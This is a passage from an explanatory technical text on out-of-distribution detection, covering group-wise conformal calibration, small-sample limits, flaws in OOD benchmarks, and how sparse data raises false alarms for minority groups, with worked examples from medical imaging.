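The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over patients as well as calibration sets. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients whose images are all ID, and 500 of them belong to a group whose images the detector tends to score as unusual. If the detector flags 200 of those 500 (40%) and 300 of the other 9,500 (3.2%), the overall rate is still 5%, even though the group makes up a twentieth of the patients and receives two-fifths of the false alarms.

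More calibration data will not correct this. A larger sample brings the overall rate closer to 5% but leaves the group's rate near 40%. The detector could even flag every member of the group and nobody else while still meeting its target.

The developer can give each group its own threshold, a method called Mondrian calibration. It sorts the calibration examples into groups that don't overlap and compares each new input's score only with the scores from its own group. The ranking argument then applies within each group, so each group's average false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

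Separate thresholds make the detector miss more OOD images in the group it had flagged too often. In an invented example, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for most people's ID images, 1.6 for the small group's ID images, and 3 for everyone's OOD images. A shared threshold of 1.86 gives roughly the false-alarm rates above and misses 13% of OOD images in both groups. Raising the small group's threshold to 3.25 and lowering everyone else's to 1.64 makes both false-alarm rates 5%, but the detector then misses 60% of the small group's OOD images and 9% of everyone else's.

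The score's AUROC is still 0.84 within the small group and 0.98 among everyone else, because changing the thresholds does not affect it. Separate thresholds only give the small group fewer false alarms in exchange for more missed OOD images. That can still be worthwhile if an unnecessary referral does more harm than a missed OOD image, but a clinic that compares only false-alarm rates will think it has removed the disparity.

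### The 19-example limit

Splitting the calibration set also leaves each group with less data. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of calibration examples in the group. With 18 examples this is 1/19, or 5.3%, so at a 5% false-alarm target the detector can never flag an image from that group, which gives it a false-alarm rate of zero but makes it miss every OOD input.

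The table applies the Beta formula to groups of different sizes at a 5% target. The last column gives the range of false-alarm rates across the middle 90% of calibration sets.

| Calibration examples in the group | The detector flags scores above | Average false-alarm rate | Range for 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | the highest | 5.0% | 0.3% to 14.6% |
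| 38 | the highest | 2.6% | 0.1% to 7.6% |
| 100 | the 5th-highest | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | the 50th-highest | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% |

A group with 19 examples has just enough for a usable threshold, but its false-alarm rate depends heavily on which 19 people are in the sample. With 38 examples, the threshold is higher than it needs to be. The detector can flag only inputs that score above all 38, because flagging those above the second-highest score would give an average false-alarm rate of 2/39, or 5.1%, just over the 5% limit. A 39th example would bring that rate down to 5%.

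Groups can easily be this small. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), which calibrates prediction sets separately for groups of survey respondents, had 355 calibration examples in its largest group and 32 in its smallest. If a group supplies 1% of inputs, a random calibration set needs 1,900 examples to include 19 from that group on average, and 10,000 to include 100.

Aldirawi and Guo prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) that no formula can remove this limit if it uses only the group's own scores, involves no randomness and ignores the order of the examples. Suppose such a rule sets a finite threshold from 18 scores. We can add a nineteenth score above that threshold, then pick one of the 19 at random as the new input and use the other 18 to set the threshold. One time in 19, we pick the high score and the detector raises a false alarm. Since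 1/19 is more than 5%, the rule breaks its guarantee for this collection of scores, so a rule that keeps its guarantee can't set a finite threshold from 18 scores.

The proof does not rule out using data from similar groups, but the guarantee then depends on how similar they are. The proof also does not apply to randomised rules. With nine calibration examples, a detector could toss a coin whenever an input scored higher than all nine and flag it only on heads. Its false-alarm rate would be half of 1/10, exactly 5%, but two patients with identical images could get different results.

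Mondrian calibration also requires each new input to be assigned to a group. The detector can use age or clinic if these are on record, but not the disease, because that is what the classifier is meant to determine. It can instead compute a separate p-value for each known disease and flag the image only if all of them are 5% or less. But if any disease has fewer than 19 calibration examples, its p-value is always above 5%, so the detector can never flag anything. The skin-lesion contest supplied 239 dermatofibromas, so a developer who held back 5% of them for calibration would have only about 12.

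### No useful guarantee for every individual

A developer may not know in advance which groups a detector will work badly for, so a guarantee for each individual would be ideal. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) examined how close a method can come to this without assumptions about the data. They considered intervals for a numerical outcome, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure after taking a drug. Intervals that contain the true outcome 95% of the time overall could miss it for every patient under 25, as long as they did better than 95% for older patients.

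Earlier theorems, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that a method cannot usefully guarantee 95% coverage for every combination of patient features. When the features vary continuously, a method with that guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every combination. This is because the sample almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the new patient's features, and without assumptions, the outcome could behave differently for that exact combination.

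A similar argument applies to flags, because a detector cannot distinguish a foreign input from a rare ID kind that is missing from its sample. If it guaranteed every ID kind a false-alarm rate of 5%, however rare, it could flag inputs unlike anything in the calibration set only about 5% of the time, no more often than if it flagged 5% of all inputs at random.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement of 95% interval coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell on one subgroup of 10%, its error rate would be 0.5% / 0.1 = 5%. Their main theorem is that, for continuous features, no method that meets the requirement can produce intervals that are essentially narrower on average than the crude method's. For a detector, the crude method would be to lower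 the overall false-alarm target from 5% to 0.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration examples and lets many more OOD inputs through.

It is difficult to give a useful guarantee for every subgroup because a subgroup can be any set of patients, even ones with nothing in common, and there are far too many such sets to check with a finite sample. Useful guarantees are possible when the developer names a limited collection of groups in advance. Barber and colleagues give a method that computes an interval width for each group and uses the largest width among the groups to which a patient belongs. They prove that the intervals are close to the best of their kind if the collection is simple enough for the amount of data.

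### Guarantees for chosen groups

Groups often overlap, because each patient has an age, a sex and a skin tone. Mondrian calibration would need a separate group for every combination, and ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by fitting one function that sets each person's threshold from their group memberships. The randomised version achieves exactly the target coverage in every chosen group, even when groups overlap.

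The version without randomness never falls below the target, but it can exceed it by as much as

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population)

With ten groups, 1,000 calibration examples and a group that makes up 5% of the population, this comes to 0.20. At a 95% target, the bound therefore allows 100% coverage in that group, which would mean a detector never flags its members. The guarantee alone does not rule this out, and Mondrian calibration has the same result in groups with fewer than 19 calibration examples.

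Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these guarantees, but small groups still need more data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows partial group membership, which helps when records omit an attribute such as ethnicity and the developer can only estimate it. Its error scales inversely with the square root of the number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives guarantees that hold with high probability for the specific calibration set in use. Its basic bound divides the possible shortfall in coverage by the group's share of the population, so the possible shortfall is 20 times as large for a 5% group as for the whole population.

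Aldirawi and Guo tested two approaches to overlapping groups. The first calibrates each group separately and accepts whatever any of a person's groups would accept. For a detector, this means flagging an input only if its score exceeds the threshold of every group the person belongs to. This keeps false alarms within the target but can be too cautious. The second calibrates the combined rule directly, which sometimes recovers the lost precision. Neither was better in every experiment, and the experiments included scores from an eye-disease classifier.

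All of these methods need the developer to name the groups. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) instead searches a model's features for groups with poor coverage. These groups can be harder to interpret than ones based on age or sex.

A detector can also compare each input mainly with similar calibration examples, without defining groups. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for contextual anomalies, such as a number of bicycle rentals that is normal at the 18:00 peak but strange at another hour. Each comparison then relies on less data, and Wu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the method could do worse than ordinary conformal p-values when calibration data were scarce. They compensate by also using the unlabelled test inputs, weighted to allow for novelties among them.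 This improved detection in their experiments, but the p-values still have only the average guarantee, so an hour with few past rentals can have a false-alarm rate well above the target if other hours are below it.

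## Benchmarks and what their scores leave out

A conformal threshold limits false alarms, but developers cannot learn from it how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. They estimate that number using benchmarks that mix known ID and OOD inputs.

### The standard test

Most researchers use some version of the test that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced. In the ImageNet version that Zhang and colleagues set out, the steps are as follows:

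1. Take a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.
2. Score 45,000 other ImageNet images, which serve as the ID inputs.
3. Score images from five other collections, which serve as the OOD inputs. SSB-Hard (49,000 images) and NINCO (5,879) are near-OOD. The far-OOD collections are iNaturalist (wildlife photographs), Textures and OpenImage-O (general photographs).
4. Compute AUROC and FPR95 for each collection.

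Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours, that developers need data to choose. Zhang and colleagues set aside another 5,000 ImageNet images for this, along with 1,763 OOD images from classes that do not appear in the test. Earlier researchers, including those who proposed ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, had chosen settings on the test images, which can make a method look better than it is. Even a separate OOD sample is hard to get in practice, since no hospital has a collection of the OOD images it will receive next year.

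### Known objects in the OOD images

The test assumes that no OOD image shows anything from an ID class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common collections and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of those from Places, a collection of scenes, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-Hard and 25.6% from Textures. The figures for OpenImage-O and a set of iNaturalist plants were only 4.9% and 2.5%. Sometimes the labels overlapped, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an ImageNet object happened to be in the picture, such as a zebra in a photograph filed under "striped".

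Test images that contain ImageNet objects can make a better classifier look worse. In a photograph of a flying fox, a strong classifier recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class. The test counted its confidence as a miss, but gave a weaker classifier a success for predicting "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. On Species, more than 85% of the images counted as misses for one strong detector contained ImageNet objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four collections, the Mahalanobis score improved more than softmax on every one, so contamination had also made the difference between the two look smaller.

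A very high score on a contaminated collection is therefore suspicious. Suppose a detector ranked every Places image without ImageNet objects as stranger than all ID images, and treated the other 59.5% like ID images. Its AUROC would be 0.405 + 0.595 × 0.5, or 0.70. Yet *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.946 on Places for the best of 21 detectors on a recent classifier, EVA02-L. If the 59.5% figure is right, that detector ranked the images with ImageNet objects as stranger than ordinary ImageNet images in at least nine out of ten comparisons. Flagging these images is understandable, since some of the objects are small or in the background, but the benchmark counts it as correct even though Bitterwolf and colleagues would count the images as ID.

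Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid this problem. They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from Species, and checked each against dictionary definitions, biological taxonomies and Wikipedia. By their rules, a northern elephant seal is OOD because it is not a sea lion, which is an ImageNet class. A Sumatran orangutan is not OOD because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", even though the Latin name attached to that class covers only the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and dropped any image that showed or might have shown an ImageNet object.

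The out-of-distribution (OOD) classes in the NINCO benchmark were chosen to be varied and difficult, and the NINCO paper points out that nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might meet. Miss rates on NINCO are therefore useful for comparing detectors, but they don't estimate how often a detector will miss OOD inputs in use.

### A trained class labelled as OOD

A developer can also mistakenly label a class as OOD when the model was trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* traces an AUROC of 0.326 to this error. The model sorted scanned business documents, and the detector measured how the model's internal representation of a document changed when parts of the network were masked. The test used memos as the near-OOD class because they resemble other documents. But the model had been trained on memos, and the detector had learned from those same memos what a familiar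 document looks like. It therefore ranked new memos as more familiar than new documents from the other classes.

After memos were deleted from the training data and the model was retrained, the same detector reached an AUROC of 0.911. Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937 and neighbour distance from 0.634 to 0.924. An AUROC of 0.326 is an obvious warning because it is far worse than guessing, but a developer could easily attribute 0.555 or 0.634 to a hard test.

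The paper therefore proposes a check that doesn't require retraining the model. The developer trains a simple classifier on labeled examples to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data. The classifier can separate the class almost perfectly if the model has trained on it, but often can't if the class is new and resembles the old ones. Near-perfect separation with labels and an AUROC below 0.65 for ordinary detectors together suggest that the class leaked into the training data. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests.

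The check flagged only one of 24 standard data set pairings, a CIFAR-100 model tested on CIFAR-10 images, and that pairing is difficult but does not contain the error. The error therefore seems rare in established image benchmarks. It is a greater risk for a hospital that builds its own near-OOD test by relabelling a disease already in its files.

### OOD images among the known ones

The ID images can be wrong as well. Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, after a relabelling project had failed to match 2,597 of them to any ImageNet class. Two annotators separately judged each of those 2,597 images. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of similar ImageNet classes. When they disagreed, a third joined them, and all three had to agree.

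They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and no ImageNet object was visible. This left 655 images of 522 things, including a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 images turned out to belong to an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Tests that used the full validation set had counted all 655 as ID, so flagging the barb counted as a false alarm.

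The table gives results for EVA02-L, with the best of the 21 detectors chosen separately for each figure.

| OOD collection | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB-Hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, but the resulting margin of error is less than four percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap.

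Much of the difficulty comes from how Rozumnyi and colleagues found the images. They went through ImageNet's own collection process, whereas images from elsewhere may differ from ImageNet in photographic style, which a detector can exploit. ImageNet's human checkers had also accepted all of them as members of a known class, and 358 of the 655 show a close relative of that class. The 65% miss rate is therefore for lookalikes, and detectors should miss fewer of the more ordinary OOD images.

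Some models compare an image with written class names, so a developer can improve detection by adding the names of things outside the known classes. For one such model, SigLIP2-g, the best FPR95 without extra names was 71.8%. It fell to 51.3% with about 19,600 names of lookalikes suggested by a language model, and to 6.0% with the true names of the 522 things in the test. No developer would have that last list in advance, but the result supports the view that detection depends heavily on assumptions about the OOD inputs.

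### Rankings that change with the random seed

Detector rankings can be unreliable even when the images are clean. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained three public variants of the ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10, and each classified 93% to 95% of test images correctly. But when the OOD images were house numbers, a detector based on the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.89 with one variant, 0.80 with another and 0.70 with the third.

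They then trained one architecture ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy barely changed, but the AUROC of neighbour distance varied by 0.50 between the best and worst runs, and its rank among seven detectors ranged from first to last. Softmax's AUROC varied by only 0.03. By comparison, the best detector in a widely used set of benchmarks led the runner-up by 0.001 to 0.025. Testing on a different random selection of OOD images changed AUROC by only about 0.01, so a larger test set would not have removed the instability.

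When the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, energy, the largest logit and softmax kept the same top three places in all ten runs. The detectors that use features varied most. Szyc and colleagues suggest that this is because these detectors must describe the ID data in about 2,000 dimensions from only 5,000 images per class. Detectors that use logits can also be unstable, since the AUROC of softmax varied by 0.36 over eight runs of a language model that classified news articles.

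The amount of training data can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets* (2021) reports that the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of 16 pairings of data sets when the networks were trained on all the in-distribution data, but on only 3 of 16 when they were trained on a tenth of it. A developer with little data therefore can't assume that the winner of a large benchmark is the best choice.

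Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained their main networks with five random seeds and used statistical tests to group the detection scores that they could not distinguish from the best. These top groups had 2.5 members on average by their main measure and 4.1 by FPR95, so a benchmark that names one winner often overstates a small difference. The groups also changed with the training method. On one convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance was in the top group for the most distant images only when training had included an option to abstain.

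How researchers group the OOD datasets also affects which detection scores lead. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied on far-OOD images under the usual division into near and far. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier added a middle category, one score led in that category and two others led on the most distant images.

### When OOD inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than a deployed system would receive. If 1% of a clinic's 10,000 images are OOD, a detector that catches 80% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate will raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms will be correct.

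AUROC does not reflect this, because it compares one OOD input with one ID input at a time, regardless of how common each kind is. If OOD and ID scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96. For half of the alarms to be correct, the clinic would have to raise the threshold until the detector caught only about 45% of OOD images.

Some researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the area summarises precision over all thresholds. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, includes both AUPR and AUROC.

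However, precision depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test. When each dataset is combined with 45,000 ID images, NINCO makes up 12% of the total and SSB-Hard 52%. A detector with the clinic's error rates would have a precision of 68% on the first mix and 95% on the second, compared with 14% in the clinic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) therefore reports AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs.

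AUPR can also be unfair to some groups. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that AUPR is not generally better than AUROC when positives are rare, and that it can favour improvements in subpopulations where positives are more common. If one hospital sends more OOD images than another, choosing the detector with the highest AUPR may mainly improve detection at the first hospital.

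### One figure for every group

A pooled false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups even when the groups are the same size. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) took the CIFAR-10 network from the original energy experiments and set one threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate overall, but the rates for the ten classes differed widely. They then simulated changes in how common each class was, without changing the images within each class. The overall rate moved by about one percentage point, so the 5% depended partly on the benchmark's equal class sizes.

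*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) gives an example from tissue images. A threshold that accepted 99% of the known data overall flagged almost no healthy tissue but a significant share of the known abnormalities.

Pooling can also distort AUROC. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) gives an invented example about the boxes that an object detector draws around things in an image. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. ID boxes average 10 if they are small and 0 if they are large, and OOD boxes average 2 points higher at either size. The AUROC is 0.92 among boxes of one size but 0.71 when all boxes are pooled, because practically every large OOD box scores lower than every small ID box and so looks more familiar.

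If the two sizes are equally common, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes flags 10% of the small ID boxes and none of the large ones, but misses every large OOD box. The pooled AUROC can also be too high. It would be 0.96 if all the OOD boxes in the example were small, even though the detector would be no better at telling ID from OOD boxes of the same size.

Separate figures for each group require enough examples. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a false-alarm rate of p₁ = 5% in one group from p₂ = 10% in another, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level. Writing p̄ for the average of the two rates, the number of ID examples needed in each group is

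n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

which comes to about 435. If a group supplies 5% of patients, a random test set needs about 8,700 ID images to include that many from the group, and if it supplies 1%, the test set needs 43,500.

Many test sets are too small to measure the false-alarm rate of each class reliably. The ImageNet test has 45,000 in-distribution images but only about 45 per class. If a class has an actual false-alarm rate of 10%, there is about a 16% chance that two or fewer of its 45 images will be flagged, which would make its measured rate less than 5%.

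Misses are even harder to compare across groups, because OOD examples are usually scarcer than in-distribution ones. Telling an 80% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 290 OOD examples per group. NINCO averages 92 images per class, and Fi-ImageNet-1k averages little more than one.

### What a deployment test should report

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) argues that evaluation should take into account that any practical system has to choose a single threshold. A deployment test should therefore fix the threshold, or one threshold per group, before anyone looks at the test data, then report the rates of false alarms and misses at that setting, with AUROC as extra information. Each rate should include a margin of error and the number of examples it is based on.

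| Group | False alarms among ID images | 95% interval | Misses among OOD images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 3% to 5% | 60 of 300 (20%) | 16% to 25% |
| Small group | 12 of 100 (12%) | 7% to 20% | 5 of 15 (33%) | 15% to 58% |
| Everyone | 92 of 2,100 (4.4%) | 4% to 5% | 65 of 315 (21%) | 17% to 25% |

The bottom row looks acceptable, but the small group clearly receives more false alarms. Fifteen examples are too few to tell whether the detector also misses more of that group's OOD images, so the clinic should collect more before treating the two miss rates as equal.

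The report should also convert these rates into the expected numbers of correct and false alarms per 10,000 images, for several plausible shares of OOD images, because the clinic will rarely know the true share. It should list misses separately for each kind of OOD input, such as new diseases and accidental photographs, because the average miss rate depends on how many of each the tester happened to include.

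A clinic needs test results from the specific network it will use. Szyc and colleagues recommend training a network several times and reporting the spread of results, which is the right way to compare methods. But a clinic installs only one of those networks, and that network's detector may be much better or worse than the average.

Evaluations of detectors for systems that act over time should include how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault. It measured detection delay separately from ranking and false alarms, because a detector can give high scores to most of the moments after a fault and still raise the alarm too late for the lander to recover. Several detectors were accurate at detecting corrupted observations, but observations that arrived late were still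 hard to detect.

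## Inputs from thinly sampled regions of the data

Thin data coverage alone can cause a detector to raise more false alarms for a small group than for everyone else, even when all the group's members are in-distribution and vary no more than other people do. Many detectors score an input by its distance from training examples or from averages of them, and these distances tend to be larger for groups with few examples.

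### Farther neighbours

Suppose n training examples lie evenly spread through a region of volume 1 in d dimensions. Each has about 1/n of the volume to itself, and a cube of that volume has sides of length

(1/n)^(1/d)

This is roughly the distance from one example to the next. *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution* (Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti, 2003) derives the exact average distance and confirms that it shrinks at this rate as n grows.

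A theorem quoted in *Nearest neighbor density functional estimation from inverse Laplace transform* (2018) extends the result to data that are denser in some places than in others. With many examples, the distance between neighbours depends on n multiplied by the local density. If two groups form separate clouds of the same shape and one has a hundredth of the examples, its neighbours are 100^(1/d) times as far apart. That is 10 times as far when d is 2 and about 1.6 times when d is 10. Here d is the number of directions in which the features actually vary, which can be far below the number of features. *Intrinsic dimension of quantum sampling data from nearest-neighbor Hamming distances* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to estimate d from the distances.

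In 10 dimensions, even a factor of 1.6 is enough to cross the threshold, because neighbour distances also vary little within the large group. As the number of dimensions grows, both the increase in distance and this variation shrink, and if density is even within each group, the two effects cancel exactly. A threshold on nearest-neighbour distance that flags a share α of the large group's ID inputs then flags a share α^r of the small group's, where r is the small group's density divided by the large group's. With α = 0.05 and r = 0.01, it flags 97% of the small group's ID inputs in any number of dimensions.

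| Small group's density, relative to the large group's | Neighbour distance in 2 dimensions | Neighbour distance in 10 dimensions | Flag rate, nearest neighbour | Flag rate, tenth-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1× | 1× | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 1.4× | 1.07× | 22% | 73% |
| A tenth | 3.2× | 1.3× | 74% | over 99% |
| A hundredth | 10× | 1.6× | 97% | over 99% |

The distance to the tenth neighbour varies less between inputs, so it separates the two groups more cleanly and produces more false alarms.

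These rates are close to a worst case. Real groups are sparser towards their edges, and the sparse edge of the large group raises the threshold, so the detector flags fewer of the small group's images. Real groups also overlap, and if the network represents a small group's images much like everyone else's, other people's images serve as their neighbours and the problem mostly disappears.

### Poorly estimated averages

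The Mahalanobis score needs a mean for each class, and a mean computed from few examples is inaccurate. If a class has m training examples and d features, and the covariance is exactly right, a new member's average squared distance from the estimated mean is

d(1 + 1/m)

Even a small excess d/m can push many ID inputs over the threshold, because scores cluster tightly around their average when there are many features. With 768 features, as in the language model RoBERTa, and bell-shaped classes that lie far apart, a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs from very large classes will flag about 7% from a class with 100 training examples, 25% from a class with 20, and 97% from a class with five.

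The covariance matrix is harder still to estimate. With n examples it can describe variation in at most n − 1 directions, so when n is smaller than d, the inverse that the score requires does not exist and software substitutes an approximation. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured this effect on requests to a digital assistant. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples of each kind of request, 60 in all. The score detected unfamiliar kinds of request with an AUROC of 0.850 when the covariance matrix was computed from those 60 examples, and 0.989 when it was computed from about 30,000 examples using the same network. The network's features were therefore good enough, and most of the loss in accuracy came from the poorly estimated matrix. Computing the matrix from about 400 examples removed most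 of that loss.

Such examples are exactly what a developer with little data lacks, so Talur and colleagues also tried shrinkage, which moves the estimated matrix Σ part of the way towards a multiple of the identity matrix I:

(1 − α)Σ + α(average variance) × I

They set α to 0.1. In repeated five-example tests, shrinkage raised the average AUROC from 0.851 to 0.944 on the same data set, and from 0.714 to 0.949 on a version with only three broad kinds of request. It made little difference on a data set with 150 kinds, where five examples of each gave 750 in total. Even with shrinkage, the Mahalanobis score was only roughly level with energy, which needs no covariance matrix and reached 0.939 on the first data set.

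Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes provides more data for estimating it, but the matrix poorly fits classes that vary in unusual ways. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariances of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found larger differences than sampling error would produce. Some classes varied more than average in nearly every direction, so a shared matrix makes their ordinary members look out-of-distribution. Estimating a separate matrix for each class is difficult because an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

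Linderman and colleagues compromise by giving each class its own covariance matrix but pulling it towards the shared one. They report improvements over existing detectors, especially when classes have few examples and differ in covariance, although the full version could still overfit. Their approach also widens the distribution of a class with few examples to allow for error in its estimated mean. However, it multiplies each class's density by its number of training examples, so if two inputs fit their classes equally well, the one from the rarer class looks more out-of-distribution.

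### Measuring data coverage

Developers can look for thin regions before they install a detector. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) describes two existing checks. For categorical data, the developer counts the examples that match each combination of attributes, such as Hispanic women, and calls a combination uncovered if the count is too low. For numerical data, the developer counts the examples within a fixed radius of a point. Both checks give a yes-or-no answer, so two nearly identical people can get opposite answers.

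Shahbazi and Asudeh propose a graded measure for each prediction. It starts with the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example, and finds the share of training examples whose own k-th neighbour is no farther away. The developer also guesses what share of the data are outliers and how uncertain that guess is. In their worked example, the new input is more isolated than nine of ten training examples, and the developer guesses 20% outliers, give or take 10 percentage points. The probability that the input is an outlier is then

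Φ((0.9 − 0.8) / 0.1) = 0.84

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result depends heavily on the guess, since a guess of 10% outliers would give 0.50.

Their second ingredient is disagreement among the labels of the k nearest examples, which they measure by entropy. It is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when two labels are equally common. Writing Pₒ for the first quantity and Pᵤ for the second, they define two distrust measures:

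strong distrust = Pₒ × Pᵤ

weak distrust = Pₒ + Pᵤ − PₒPᵤ

Strong distrust is high only when an input is both isolated and surrounded by mixed labels, while weak distrust is high when either condition holds. The formulas treat these conditions as independent, which is doubtful because an isolated input's neighbours come from a wider area and so are more likely to have different labels.

A toy example shows why it matters both how close an input is to the data and whether the nearby examples share a label. A model with a straight decision boundary is more than 90% accurate on test data from a narrow, slanted cloud of points, but the true boundary is a circle. Of four new points, one is deep in the cloud among examples with the same label, so its prediction is trustworthy. Another is in the cloud among examples with mixed labels, so its prediction is less trustworthy. The other two are far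 outside the cloud, and the nearest examples to each all share a label. The model is right about one of these two and wrong about the other, but the developer could not have determined which from the data.

Shahbazi and Asudeh claim that prediction intervals, conformal prediction and class probabilities all miss isolated points like these. They offer no demonstration for prediction intervals, but they show it for the other two on one artificial data set, where a distant point got a single confident label at every setting they tried. That failure comes from the softmax-based score they used. A conformal p-value based on neighbour distance would have been small for a point so far from the data.

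In their experiments, several kinds of model made more errors as distrust rose, on several kinds of data. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because, for several real data sets, they moved the outliers from the training data to the test set, so the models had to predict in regions that the experiment had emptied of training data. The results for credit-card defaults in Taiwan are better evidence that isolation predicts error among ID inputs, because the pattern also held there when they simply split the data.

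### Atypicality and confidence

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, study the same problem in neural networks. They define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −maxᵧ log P(x | y)

which is high when x is improbable under every class y. The atypicality of a class is −log P(y), so it is high for rare classes. In the skin-lesion contest, it would be 0.68 for moles and 4.66 for dermatofibromas. An input can be typical of a rare class, and an odd-looking mole is atypical despite belonging to the commonest one.

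Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate input atypicality from the class Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis score, so their estimate equals half that score plus a constant. They therefore treat as evidence of an unreliable prediction the same measure that is used in detection as evidence of a foreign input. They combine atypicality with the model's confidence to sort predictions into four quadrants.

| Atypicality | Confidence | Quadrant | Their example |
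|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Reliable | an ordinary golden retriever |
| Low | Low | Ambiguous | a picture that is both a hog and a comic book |
| High | High | Extrapolation | a toy hog, unlike any training image |
| High | Low | Untrustworthy | an origami hog |

A system that defers only when confidence is low will catch the origami hog but answer for the toy one.

Their experiments compare confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ECE was 0.021 for the most typical fifth of test images and 0.078 for the most atypical fifth. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.007 and 0.371.

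Results were even worse for rare classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Accuracy was 72% on the most common fifth of classes and 11% on the rarest, while ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.324.

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pattern holds across 504 ImageNet models. For each model, they paired images from sparse and dense regions on which the model was equally confident. Over 80% of the models showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy (72% after correcting for the number of tests), and most were less accurate in sparse regions. Neighbour distance therefore helps predict accuracy even when confidence is known. Overfitting may explain the difference, since accuracy fell by 31.67 percentage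 points between training and validation images in sparse regions, but by only 0.6 points in dense ones.

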